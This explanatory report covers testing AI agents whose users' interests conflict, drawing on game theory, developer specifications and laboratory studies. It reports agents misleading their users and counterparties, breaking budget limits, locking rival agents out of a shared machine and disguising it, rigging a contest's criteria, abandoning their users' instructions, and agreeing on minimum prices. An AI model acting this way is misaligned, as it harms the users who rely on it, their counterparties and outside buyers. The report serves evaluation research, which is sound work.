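# Testing AI agents in real use when their users' interests conflict

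## Agents, users and conflicts of interest

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person (its user), such as sending offers, booking appointments or closing a purchase. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's answer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have mostly tested such systems in isolation, although agents increasingly deal with one another. Those agents' users often want different things. Testing an agent under these conditions means finding out how it treats its own user and how it treats everyone else.

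Suppose two people use agents to negotiate the price of a used bicycle. The seller will accept €140 or more, and the buyer will pay up to €260. Each agent's counterparty is the person or agent on the other side. Any price between the two limits is better for both people than no deal, and the €120 between the limits is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates. If the seller's agent opens at €255, concedes slowly and doesn't reveal its user's limit, it is bargaining hard but not dishonestly. But if it has read in the seller's messages that the gears slip under load, and it tells the buyer's agent that the bicycle runs perfectly, it takes money from the buyer by deceit for its own user.

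### Three arrangements

In the bicycle sale, each user has their own agent, and the conflict appears in the messages between the two sides. A tester can compare those messages with what each agent knew.

The conflict is different when one agent serves several users who disagree. For example, three flatmates might share an agent that books their holiday. One wants the cheapest week, one wants to be by the sea, and one can't travel before August. There is no counterparty, and a flatmate can lose out even if nobody lies. The agent may favour whoever writes most often, or describe a compromise to each flatmate in a way that hides what the others got.

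Agents of different users may also share a limited resource without communicating. Suppose forty members of a tennis club each have an agent that books courts. Each agent does best for its own member by holding three provisional slots and releasing two at the last minute, but if all forty do this, courts stand empty while some members can't get one. The harm from any one agent is small and falls on people it never deals with, so someone reading a transcript of that agent's work would see nothing wrong. One member's result also depends on which agents the other members have, a difficulty called interference.

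Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict where the users' interests diverge. They sort failures by the agents' goals: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, in which others need them to compete.

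### Why misleading pays, and when it stops paying

Cooperation here means keeping commitments, being honest or showing restraint in ways that leave all sides better off if they all do so. Defection means seeking a gain for one side by breaking such a commitment, misleading others or overusing a shared resource. The table illustrates both with the bicycle sale, showing each user's gain in tens of euros, with the seller's first.

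| | Buyer's agent is candid | Buyer's agent misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is candid** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Seller's agent misleads** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both agents are candid, they settle at €200, and each user gains €60. If the seller's agent hides the slipping gears, the price rises to €220. The seller gains €80, while the buyer gains €40 from the sale but then spends €20 on a repair visit that a warning would have spared him. If instead the buyer's agent invents a fault, the price drops to €180 and the seller wastes €20 having a sound part checked. If both agents mislead, the price is €200 again, but each user loses €30 to checking and delay.

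If the buyer's agent is candid, the seller gets 8 when her agent misleads and 6 when it is candid. If the buyer's agent misleads, she gets 3 when her agent also misleads and 2 when it is candid. She therefore gains by misleading whatever the other side does, and the same is true of the buyer. If both sides follow their own advantage, each gets 3, though each would get 6 if both were candid. Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, the payoffs go to the users, and the agents get nothing. An agent is inclined to mislead because it is instructed to do well for its user, so greater faithfulness to the user can strengthen that inclination unless training or a rule restrains it.

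Candour can become worthwhile when the parties may deal again. Suppose that after each deal the same two parties deal again with probability δ, and that each stays candid until the other misleads, after which both mislead for good. Staying candid is worth 6/(1 − δ) in expectation. Misleading now is worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which is 8 from the first deal and 3 from each later one. Candour is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more. Under a gentler policy, in which each side copies the other's last move, δ must be at least 0.5, because a single lie gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next deal.

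Most people don't sell a second bicycle to the same stranger, so their incentive to be honest has to come from reputation rather than repeated deals with one buyer. Let q be the chance that a lie becomes known and reduces the payoff from every later deal to 3. Honesty is then worthwhile if q is at least 2(1 − δ)/(3δ). With δ at 0.5, two lies in three would have to become known, but with δ at 0.9, about 7 per cent is enough. A private seller may trade once in five years while the agent product she uses trades every hour, so the developer has many future deals to protect and she has very few. What the marketplace records determines whether a lie damages her reputation, the product's or neither. Hammond and colleagues list difficulty in forming credible commitments, trust or reputation among the factors that stop agents from achieving gains available to both sides.

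Unlike human traders, software agents could read each other's source code and condition their play on it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes models in which this can support mutual cooperation even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Two commercial agents haggling over a bicycle usually can't inspect each other's code, so the ordinary conditions on δ and q still apply to them.

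### Why one score cannot serve

If a tester scores agents by what they win for their users, the agent that hid the gears scores 80 and the candid one 60, so the deceptive agent ranks higher. Scoring by total surplus fixes this, but it doesn't penalize an agent for acting against its own user. If a seller's agent reveals her limit of €140 and then sells at that price, she gains nothing and the buyer gains €120. The total is the same €120 that two candid agents produced by agreeing on €200.

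Testers therefore need a separate measure of loyalty, which is how faithfully an agent pursues its user's interests and reports to that user. An agent can score low on loyalty without doing anything like betraying its user. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can fully specify what they want over a large set of choices, so an agent's purchases will differ from its user's real preferences even when nothing goes wrong in the bargaining. When a seller ends up with €150, a tester has to find out whether her agent leaked her limit, misread her wish for a quick sale, or met a tough opponent.

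Counting the promises that agents keep to each other fails for a different reason, which is that it rewards collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms people outside the arrangement. Suppose two sellers offer similar bicycles, and their agents agree that neither will go below €250. Both agents keep their word, each seller gains €110, and a buyer who would pay €260 gains only €10. The agents would still get a perfect score on a simple measure of cooperation. According to Hadfield and Koh, independent pricing algorithms have kept prices above the competitive level in repeated laboratory games and in a real market. They point to work suggesting that learning algorithms may drop competitive strategies too early because they explore too little, which would mean that agents can collude without exchanging messages. Repeated dealings make honesty profitable in the bicycle sale, but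 they also make price-fixing profitable, so a market designer who extends those dealings to encourage honesty may encourage price-fixing too.

Even when no one lies, and so no one defects, agents can fail to reach deals that would benefit both users. If users can set their agents' preferences, each has reason to choose an agent that is less eager to agree than they are, because such an agent gets better terms. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom in which bargains fail. A usable test has to record at least the user's gain, whether the agent told each party the truth, the share of possible deals it closed, and the effect on outsiders.

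### What developers ask of their agents

A tester needs a standard for judging whether an agent has failed, and two large developers have published one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should give weight to their instructions and act on their behalf. Another person's negotiating agent is a non-principal, even if it is also a copy of Claude, so Claude need not follow its instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it becomes adversarial. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other person in a negotiation "without representing their interests in the negotiation". This roughly matches the distinction between hard bargaining and defection.

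The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, the product developer's instructions, the user's instructions and, last, guidelines that can be overridden. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly concerning teenage users, false premises and the model's account of its own limits. Neither notice mentions a change to the rules on lying or autonomous action, though both report small edits that they do not itemise.

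Under OpenAI's rule on lying, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by default, and only an explicit instruction can override this. "Get me the best price you can" therefore does not permit the model to invent a rival bidder. "Tell him someone else has offered €230" might permit it under this rule, though OpenAI also requires models to stay within the law and warns that using them to mislead others may breach its usage policies. Anthropic's passage on negotiation contains no exception for explicit instructions, so inventing a bidder on the user's orders could count as a failure under Anthropic's text but not under OpenAI's. Testers can separate these cases by running the same sale with no guidance on honesty, with pressure to get a high price, and with an explicit order to deceive.

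Silence is harder to judge because OpenAI counts deliberate withholding as a lie when it would materially change *the user's* understanding of the truth, and a buyer on the other side of the sale is not the user. The wording doesn't cover a seller's agent that never mentions the gears and is never asked about them. Testers have to decide beforehand whether that silence counts as misleading, and whether a false claim about the seller's lowest price does.

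Both companies ask agents to do more than obey the user. OpenAI wants an agent working autonomously to stay within an agreed scope, which covers permitted sub-goals, acceptable costs and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent may not exceed that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It should also explain side effects clearly to the user and prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users, which is relevant to the forty tennis bookings. The user's interests can also conflict with those of whoever supplies the agent. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not revenue. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests, so a marketplace may limit its agent to bicycles but shouldn't have it steer sellers into bad deals.

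Neither ranking resolves a conflict between users of equal rank. The three flatmates all write as users, and under OpenAI's ordering a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level if the two contradict each other. Read literally, this rule lets whoever writes last decide the holiday. OpenAI also asks models to consider the purpose behind instructions, and a sensible agent would presumably notice that three people are talking, but a tester would have to decide what counts as fair.

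Both companies concede that their models may fall short of these texts, so the texts provide a standard for testing but no evidence of how the models behave. The texts also differ in how easily anyone can test models against them. Anthropic grants that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and testable, but it keeps them for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise relies on the model's judgment, so graders have to use judgment too. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite that measures how well models follow the Model Spec, though this means OpenAI is testing its own models. Anthropic acknowledges that each company uses its own methods to measure two related properties, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content and readiness to admit uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

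### From the laboratory to the market

A test result can lack internal or external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which the difference a test measured was caused by the thing the tester varied. If agents with an honesty instruction got better prices, but their users also had better bicycles, the test lacks internal validity. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings, stakes and times other than those studied. Even a perfectly controlled comparison of agents selling bicycles may not show anything about how next year's model would sell cars.

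*Field Experiments* (2004), by the economists Glenn Harrison and John List, provides a vocabulary for the second problem. It describes experiments by who the subjects are, what information they bring, what goods and rules they deal with, what is at stake and the surroundings in which they act, and uses these factors to define an ordered series of four kinds of experiment. Harrison and List had human subjects in mind, but in a test of an AI agent the "subject" is both the person who gives the instructions and the system that carries them out. Anthropic counts the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools and the environment as parts of the agent along with the model, and a bare model in a laboratory lacks most of these.

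A *conventional laboratory experiment* uses a standard pool of subjects, typically students, and an abstract task with imposed rules. Hadfield and Koh describe a counterpart for agents, an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which language models played a bargaining game of alternating offers, taking turns to propose how to split a sum. Their play broadly matched the theoretical prediction. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that they may generalise better than experiments on people, because experimenters can make the stakes for an agent mirror real ones. That seems only partly right, because a prompt can state that €200 is at risk, but no one loses €200, and no anxious seller reads the messages and steps in.

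An *artefactual field experiment* uses the same abstract task as a laboratory experiment but recruits subjects from the field. People who regularly trade used bicycles could brief the agents they already use, with their usual settings and tools, and have those agents play the payoff table above for small sums. If the result differed from the laboratory result, that would suggest that the users' instructions or the product around the model caused the difference, since the game is the same.

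In a *framed field experiment*, the goods, the task or the information also come from the field, but the subjects still know they are taking part in a study. For example, volunteers buy and sell real bicycles for real money. Project Deal, Anthropic's trial of agents trading real goods, is a framed field experiment.

In a *natural field experiment*, people do a task where they normally do it and do not know they are part of an experiment. A marketplace might randomly assign its sellers' agents one of two instructions about disclosing faults, then compare prices, complaints and returns. Random assignment can also give such a trial good internal validity, if one seller's instruction does not affect another seller's results. Petrol prices observed after stations adopt pricing software are field evidence, but they do not come from a field experiment because no researcher assigned the software.

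Harrison and List's condition that subjects be unaware that they are in an experiment must also apply to the model, which may detect signs of a test that its user never sees. OpenAI instructs its models to act as if their side effects were real even when they are probably in a simulation or an evaluation, but testers have to measure whether a given model does so.

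## Laboratory tests of agents whose users disagree

Most controlled evidence on agents whose users have conflicting interests comes from conventional laboratory experiments, usually with no human users. The experimenter can change one thing, such as whether the agent has a user to consult, and keep everything else the same.

### Separate agents for each user

Companies already sell agents that deal with strangers on a customer's behalf. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), Bojie Li and Noah Shi list products that dispute bills by phone, ask small businesses for prices and book restaurant tables. They argue that most agent tests leave out the other party.

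Tests that include a counterparty usually replace each user with a written description, which the agent receives before it starts. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this shortcut changes the results. Its framework, PRESENT, runs each negotiation in two versions. In one, the agent reads its user's preferences and limits in its instructions and then bargains alone. In the other, only the user starts with that information. The user, played by a language model, briefs the agent before the first offer, answers its questions during the bargaining and must consent before a deal becomes final. It can't see the messages between the two agents, so it depends on its agent's reports. The counterparty's agent works from written instructions in both versions.

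Pan and colleagues used seven games. In five, the payout depends on a single amount, such as an engineer's hourly rate, the split of $100 or the price of a used bicycle that the seller values at $650 and the buyer at $750. In the other two, the players divide several kinds of item that they value differently. Three of the games came from Li and Shi's test set. Pan and colleagues removed instructions that permitted agents to make unsupported claims, so any misconduct they found was unprompted. Eight models from four developers each played both sides of every game 100 times per version, for a total of 11,200 runs.

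The side with an active user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The increase was 35.8 per cent in a simple buying and selling game but only 1.4 per cent in a car sale. In the buying and selling game, the two payouts from any completed deal add up to $50, so unless more deals closed, the extra money came from the other side. The two item-dividing games, where both players can gain by swapping things they value differently, showed no clear change. An active user therefore seems mainly to have helped the agent take a larger share of the surplus.

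The change in the agents' bargaining fits this. On average, agents with a user made more demanding opening offers, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 17.4 per cent of runs, up from 2.9 per cent. One user described its target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and its agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues don't count this as misconduct because it can be a legitimate tactic. A tester who had decided beforehand that false claims about a user's limit are misleading would count it and report a much larger rise in dishonesty.

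The counts cover six kinds of misconduct, three toward the user and three toward the counterparty. An agent can misreport the negotiation to its user, claim to have done something it didn't do, or invent a reason to hurry. With the counterparty, it can misstate where the negotiation stands, invent urgency, or offer terms outside the scope of the deal. The share of agents that did at least one of these things to a counterparty was 2.6 per cent without a user and 5.5 per cent with one. Agents committed misconduct toward their user in 14.3 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, an agent urged its user to accept a price because the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. This last rate has no baseline, because an agent without a user has nobody on its own side to mislead.

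Not all of this misconduct is defection. The most common offence against counterparties was misstating what had happened in the negotiation. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that claimed the other side had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. That could be a lie or an arithmetic error. The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout was close to zero, which fits error better than strategy. A tester who recorded only prices would have missed the false claim, whether or not it was deliberate.

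The rate also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50.0 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 per cent. Without Haiku, the average falls from 14.3 per cent across all eight models to about 9 per cent. A different selection of models could easily have halved or doubled the average.

A user provides information, encouragement and corrections, and any of these might have caused the changes. Pan and colleagues therefore added a passive user, who could be consulted but answered only with a fixed neutral line such as "I'll leave it to you". In another condition, the user participated fully in the opening briefing and was passive after that.

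| Condition | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | baseline | not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| User active in the opening briefing only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout gain disappears when the user is passive, so it depends on what the user tells the agent. But much of the misconduct remains, and the simulated users can't have talked their agents into it, because a passive user only ever writes "I'll leave it to you".

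It is less clear that the user's presence itself is responsible. Even a passive user gives the agent a second conversation to track and more reports to write, and the agent can get something wrong in each report. One of the additional tests, on four of the models, gives this explanation some support. When Pan and colleagues removed the step in which the user consents to the final deal, misconduct toward users fell from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent, presumably because the agent no longer had to present the deal for approval. Letting the user read the agents' exchange made no difference (13.9 per cent), even though the user could then have checked every report. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase in misconduct toward counterparties, and Pan and colleagues say they can't fully account for the rest.

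The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the misconduct in the transcripts. When the team compared its labels with one author's on 20 negotiations, its F1 score was 0.84 per negotiation (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Twenty negotiations is a small sample for estimating the error rate on events that occur in 3 to 5 per cent of runs. The choice of model for the simulated user made little difference. In two games with three agent models, misconduct of any kind rose from 0.9 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent with each of the three user models tested.

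PRESENT gives both sides the same model, while in a real market one side will often have the better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy from and sell to one another. They traded real products, from electronics to houses, at prices based on actual retail prices. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget the only correct result is no deal.

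The study estimated how much money a user loses by having a weak agent. It compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than the baseline, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. A weak seller's profit falls by a larger proportion than the price, because the wholesale cost stays the same. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so the figures mainly reflect house sales and may not apply to cheaper goods such as bicycles. The user with the weaker agent loses money and may never learn why, but under this report's definitions this is hard bargaining, not defection, because the stronger agent needn't mislead anyone.

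Some agents also broke their own users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, against 2.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices below cost in 7.9 per cent of cases. When buyers' agents had a large budget, they tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points depending on the budget. Some buyers' agents paid more than the listed price after the seller's agent asked for their budget early on and they revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary.

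These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The failures are still worth testing for, and newer benchmarks do so on a larger scale. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has 10,298 test cases in 42 scenarios. Some involve information that a counterparty could exploit if the agent disclosed it, and others involve outsiders who influence the agent's advice on finance or shopping. In tests where models play each other, an agent's score depends on its opponent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), by Dylan Zongmin Liu, addresses this with a counterparty that follows fixed economic rules. The counterparty also reads what the agent discloses, so a leak can affect the outcome.

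Unlike the tests above, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had people as users. Its 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and could propose swaps, such as seven red for three green. Players received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from the same model. As an adviser, the model suggested a move; as a coach, it commented on the move the player had planned; and as a delegate, it made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could decline the help on any turn.

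When asked which they would want again, 44 per cent of people chose the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. But groups with access to the delegate had the best results. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible surplus. Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more than that, compared with 2.6 more for the coach and 0.6 more for the adviser. Two things weaken this evidence. After correction for making three comparisons, a difference as large as the delegate's would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10), which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to play with or without help.

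Players who had access to a delegate but didn't use it to make offers did slightly better than those who did, averaging 21.8 per cent of the possible surplus against 20.1. Players in the groups without AI averaged 17.9. Zhu, Thain and colleagues explain this by the delegates' offers, which were larger and more lopsided than people's own and often left both sides better off. The difference between these non-users and players without AI isn't statistically significant after correction either. If the difference is real, it is a case of interference that could mislead testers. Comparing users with non-users in the same group would suggest that delegating is slightly harmful, while comparing whole groups suggests that it helps.

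The game allowed only structured offers and no free conversation, so neither people nor agents had much opportunity to lie. It can show who gains from delegating, but not whether an agent would stay honest if lying were advantageous.

### One agent for several users

When several people share an agent, it has to decide whose request to carry out and what each person may learn. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bakker and colleagues (2022) on training language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. The paper's own test set, Muses-Bench, places 26 models in a simulated office where finding agreement is only one of their tasks.

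In the first task, users give contradictory orders. For example, a chief executive might halt development of a new product while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it. Each user has a level of authority, and higher levels prevail. The assistant has to select the valid requests and carry them out, and models did the latter less accurately when orders conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent for the open model GLM-5.3, and from 86 to 62 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

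The second task gives the assistant a confidential resource, such as a salary database, that only some users may consult. Unauthorised users try to gain access by pretending to have permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for helpfulness. An assistant that refused everybody would have perfect privacy, so neither score means much without the other. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of questions to 91.1 by the tenth, a drop that a single-round test would not have shown.

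The third task, arranging a meeting, most resembles the case of the three flatmates who share a booking agent, because the required participants count equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1 per cent of cases. It succeeded more often when participants gave their full availability at once (85.2 per cent) than when they gave only part of it (75.0 per cent), because in the second case it had to identify what was missing and ask the right person. An older model, Llama-3-70B, sometimes announced a consensus even though one participant had explicitly reported a conflict.

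In the first two tasks, the experimenters' rules on authority and access determine the right answer, but flatmates have no such rules. Yang and colleagues say they test whether models follow an explicit policy and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work. The interfaces they used have only one "user" role, so they had to put everyone's messages into it with name labels. Some errors may come from this format rather than from poor judgment, although changing the label style made little difference to the confidentiality results. Success in arranging meetings also depended on which model played the participants.

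*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the flatmates' holiday. An agent plans trips for groups of two to six simulated travellers, using real places and prices in China. Each traveller has a private list of things they must have, prefer, want to avoid or reject. They mention these only if the agent addresses them or a plan violates a strong preference. The agent can ask someone to compromise, or split the group for part of the trip at a penalty. About three quarters of the 650 tasks contain at least one conflict.

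Cheng and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the worst-served traveller's satisfaction score by the best-served traveller's and multiplying by 100. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 54.2, so its worst-served traveller typically had about half the satisfaction score of its best-served one. An agent can hardly be fair to preferences it hasn't asked about, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also discovered 64 per cent of the travellers' preferences, while no other model discovered more than 31 per cent.

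A ratio like this can mislead on its own. Suppose one holiday plan gives the three flatmates scores of 2, 2 and 2, and another gives them 10, 8 and 6. The first plan gets a perfect 100 for fairness and the second gets 60, although every flatmate is better off with the second. Cheng and colleagues report the group's average satisfaction separately, which helps, but they couldn't calculate the best possible plan for each group. A low ratio may therefore mean that the agent favoured someone, or that the travellers' wishes were impossible to reconcile. A tester could check by running the same trip with the messages in a different order. If a different flatmate then loses out, the agent is favouring people based on the order of their messages.

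The agents often handled the conversation with the travellers better than they planned the trip. Another language model scored how each agent had dealt with the group. GPT-5.1 received the second-highest score but came only fifth in satisfying the travellers' preferences. No model produced a physically workable itinerary in more than 12 per cent of tasks. The agents had to submit a single final plan, whereas real travellers could have sent a bad one back for correction.

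### Agents that share a resource

The tennis club members never speak to each other, but their agents still interfere with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment with this structure. Agents managed queues of computing jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

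In another experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same Python program, running on a shared machine, in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. Nobody had told the agents about each other. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work while protecting their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic then sorted the runs by how they ended:

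- **Force:** one agent settled the matter by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or by some other arrangement.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, undid the damage and asked for a human to decide.

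These labels describe only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Such a run counts as a truce even though it includes the same act as a run that ended by force. The lockout could matter a lot to someone whose work was on that machine, even if a truce followed, so a tester would need to record harmful acts as well as the ending. Anthropic notes that its more capable models weren't simply better at handling these conflicts, because they could also take forceful action more quickly.

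A truce between agents can also be bad for their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents cooperated well with each other, but their users hadn't agreed to the contest. Stopping to ask a human would have been more loyal, since the users could then have settled their own disagreement.

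Using three copies of one model probably affected the results. Anthropic found repeatedly that copies make the same choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. The bicycle sale calculations treat the two sides as separate decision-makers, an assumption that is doubtful if the same model serves both. Agents from different developers might fight less or more. Repeating the migration test with agents who know from the start that others have conflicting orders would help show how much of the fighting came from mistaking a clash of instructions for hostility.

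Anthropic also ran a pricing experiment to test for collusion. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each agent 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In its simplest form, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price approaches the cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

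Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public list of prices, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with the same costs who compete as hard as they can will also end up at the same low price. The gap between price and cost would distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic doesn't report it for this version. Prices at petrol stations that use pricing software are hard to interpret for the same reason.

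### Causes, rare situations and missing users

An experimenter can script a user who says nothing useful and see which effects remain, as Pan and colleagues did. This is hard to do in a marketplace. Simply comparing sellers who stay closely involved in a negotiation with those who don't would lack internal validity, because the involved sellers probably have more valuable goods or more experience.

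Researchers can also create situations in the laboratory that an ordinary service might take months to encounter, such as three incompatible orders on one machine or a budget below the seller's cost. Because these situations are constructed, the resulting percentages aren't forecasts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of the conflicts that Anthropic built, but the number of conflicts in real offices depends on how often people give such orders, which experiments of this kind don't measure.

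Repeating a simulated test makes its results more precise but not more realistic. Cheng and colleagues ran every travel task three times and obtained nearly identical average scores, but if their simulated travellers are more patient than real ones, repeating the tasks doesn't correct that error. Similarly, all 11,200 negotiations in PRESENT rely on written preferences with exact values, which most people selling a bicycle have never worked out.

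The chip traders were the only human users in these experiments, and they had a few dollars at stake and no way to lie. None of the experiments let a person tell an agent how honest to be, so they can't show whether people would ask an agent to deceive someone in ways they wouldn't themselves. Hardly any of the agents had a reputation to lose, so the experiments don't settle how far the prospect of future deals keeps an agent honest.

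## Does cooperation in the laboratory predict cooperation in the field?

An agent that tells the truth in a scripted sale may not do so when it sells a real bicycle. Economists have studied the same problem in people for two decades by comparing their behavior in laboratory games with their behavior elsewhere.

Most of this work uses short games, played for money, in which a player can give something up to benefit someone else. In a *dictator game*, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. In a *trust game*, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. In a *public goods game*, players contribute to a common fund, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. In a *gift exchange game*, a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality, knowing that better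 quality costs the seller more.

A game might predict how much people cooperate outside the laboratory, which people cooperate most, or what makes people cooperate more. Results that seem to contradict each other are often about different predictions.

### How a laboratory can change behaviour

The best-known argument for doubt comes from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* In their model, a person weighs money against conscience:

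U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is an action and U is how much the person values it overall. W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and this effect grows with the stakes, v. M is how much moral considerations raise or lower U. It depends on the harm to others (which also depends on v), the strength n of the social norm against the action, and the scrutiny s the person is under.

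Suppose the bicycle's owner sells it without an agent and could gain €20 by hiding the slipping gears. Suppose also that lying bothers her as much as losing €15 when nobody is watching, and as much as losing €30 when an experimenter is taking notes. She will lie in an ordinary sale and tell the truth in the laboratory, even though her preferences are the same in both places.

Scrutiny should make people look more cooperative in the laboratory than they are in an ordinary market. Levitt and List cite a dictator game in which 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 players did. Data from two other teams cast doubt on this result. Levitt and List also describe a British fruit farm where one worker's productivity reduced what the others earned. Workers took this into account only when they could observe one another.

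Low stakes should also make people more generous in the laboratory, because giving costs them less. The evidence only partly supports this. In one dictator game, raising the sum from $10 to $100 lowered the median gift from 40 to 20 per cent of the sum, although the gift itself rose from $4 to $20. Another study found no clear difference between $10 and $40, and a third found that fairness mattered at both low and high stakes in trust and gift exchange games.

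Limiting players' choices can also inflate generosity. A standard dictator game lets the player give but not take. When experimenters also allowed players to take up to $10 from the other person, players gave little. A laboratory session usually lasts about an hour, which can be too short to show whether an effect lasts. In a field experiment with paid workers, an unexpectedly generous wage raised effort for the first few hours but made no difference over the following days.

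Because of selection, laboratory participants could be more or less cooperative than people in the field. Student volunteers may be unusually keen to please a researcher, and markets may attract people who care more about money. But chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy in a trust game than students there. Context can also raise or lower cooperation, and experimenters don't fully control it. Players defect at very different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. The Orma, one of 15 small-scale communities in a comparative study, recognised a public goods game as similar to their own collections for roads and schools, and gave generously. People may also bring habits from repeated dealings into a one-off game, and an experimenter could mistake those habits for unselfishness.

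Levitt and List expect people to cooperate more in the laboratory than in large, anonymous markets, but less than they do with family and friends or in front of their children or a television audience, because laboratory games usually pair strangers who can hardly communicate.

*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) discusses Colin Camerer's defence of laboratory experiments against Levitt and List. Camerer argued that results often agree when the laboratory task closely matches the field task. If so, the problems Levitt and List describe belong to particular experiments, and better design can reduce them. Levitt and List accept part of this. They recommend linked experiments that differ in a few features, and say their warnings apply equally to generalising from one natural setting to another.

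### The sports-card dealers

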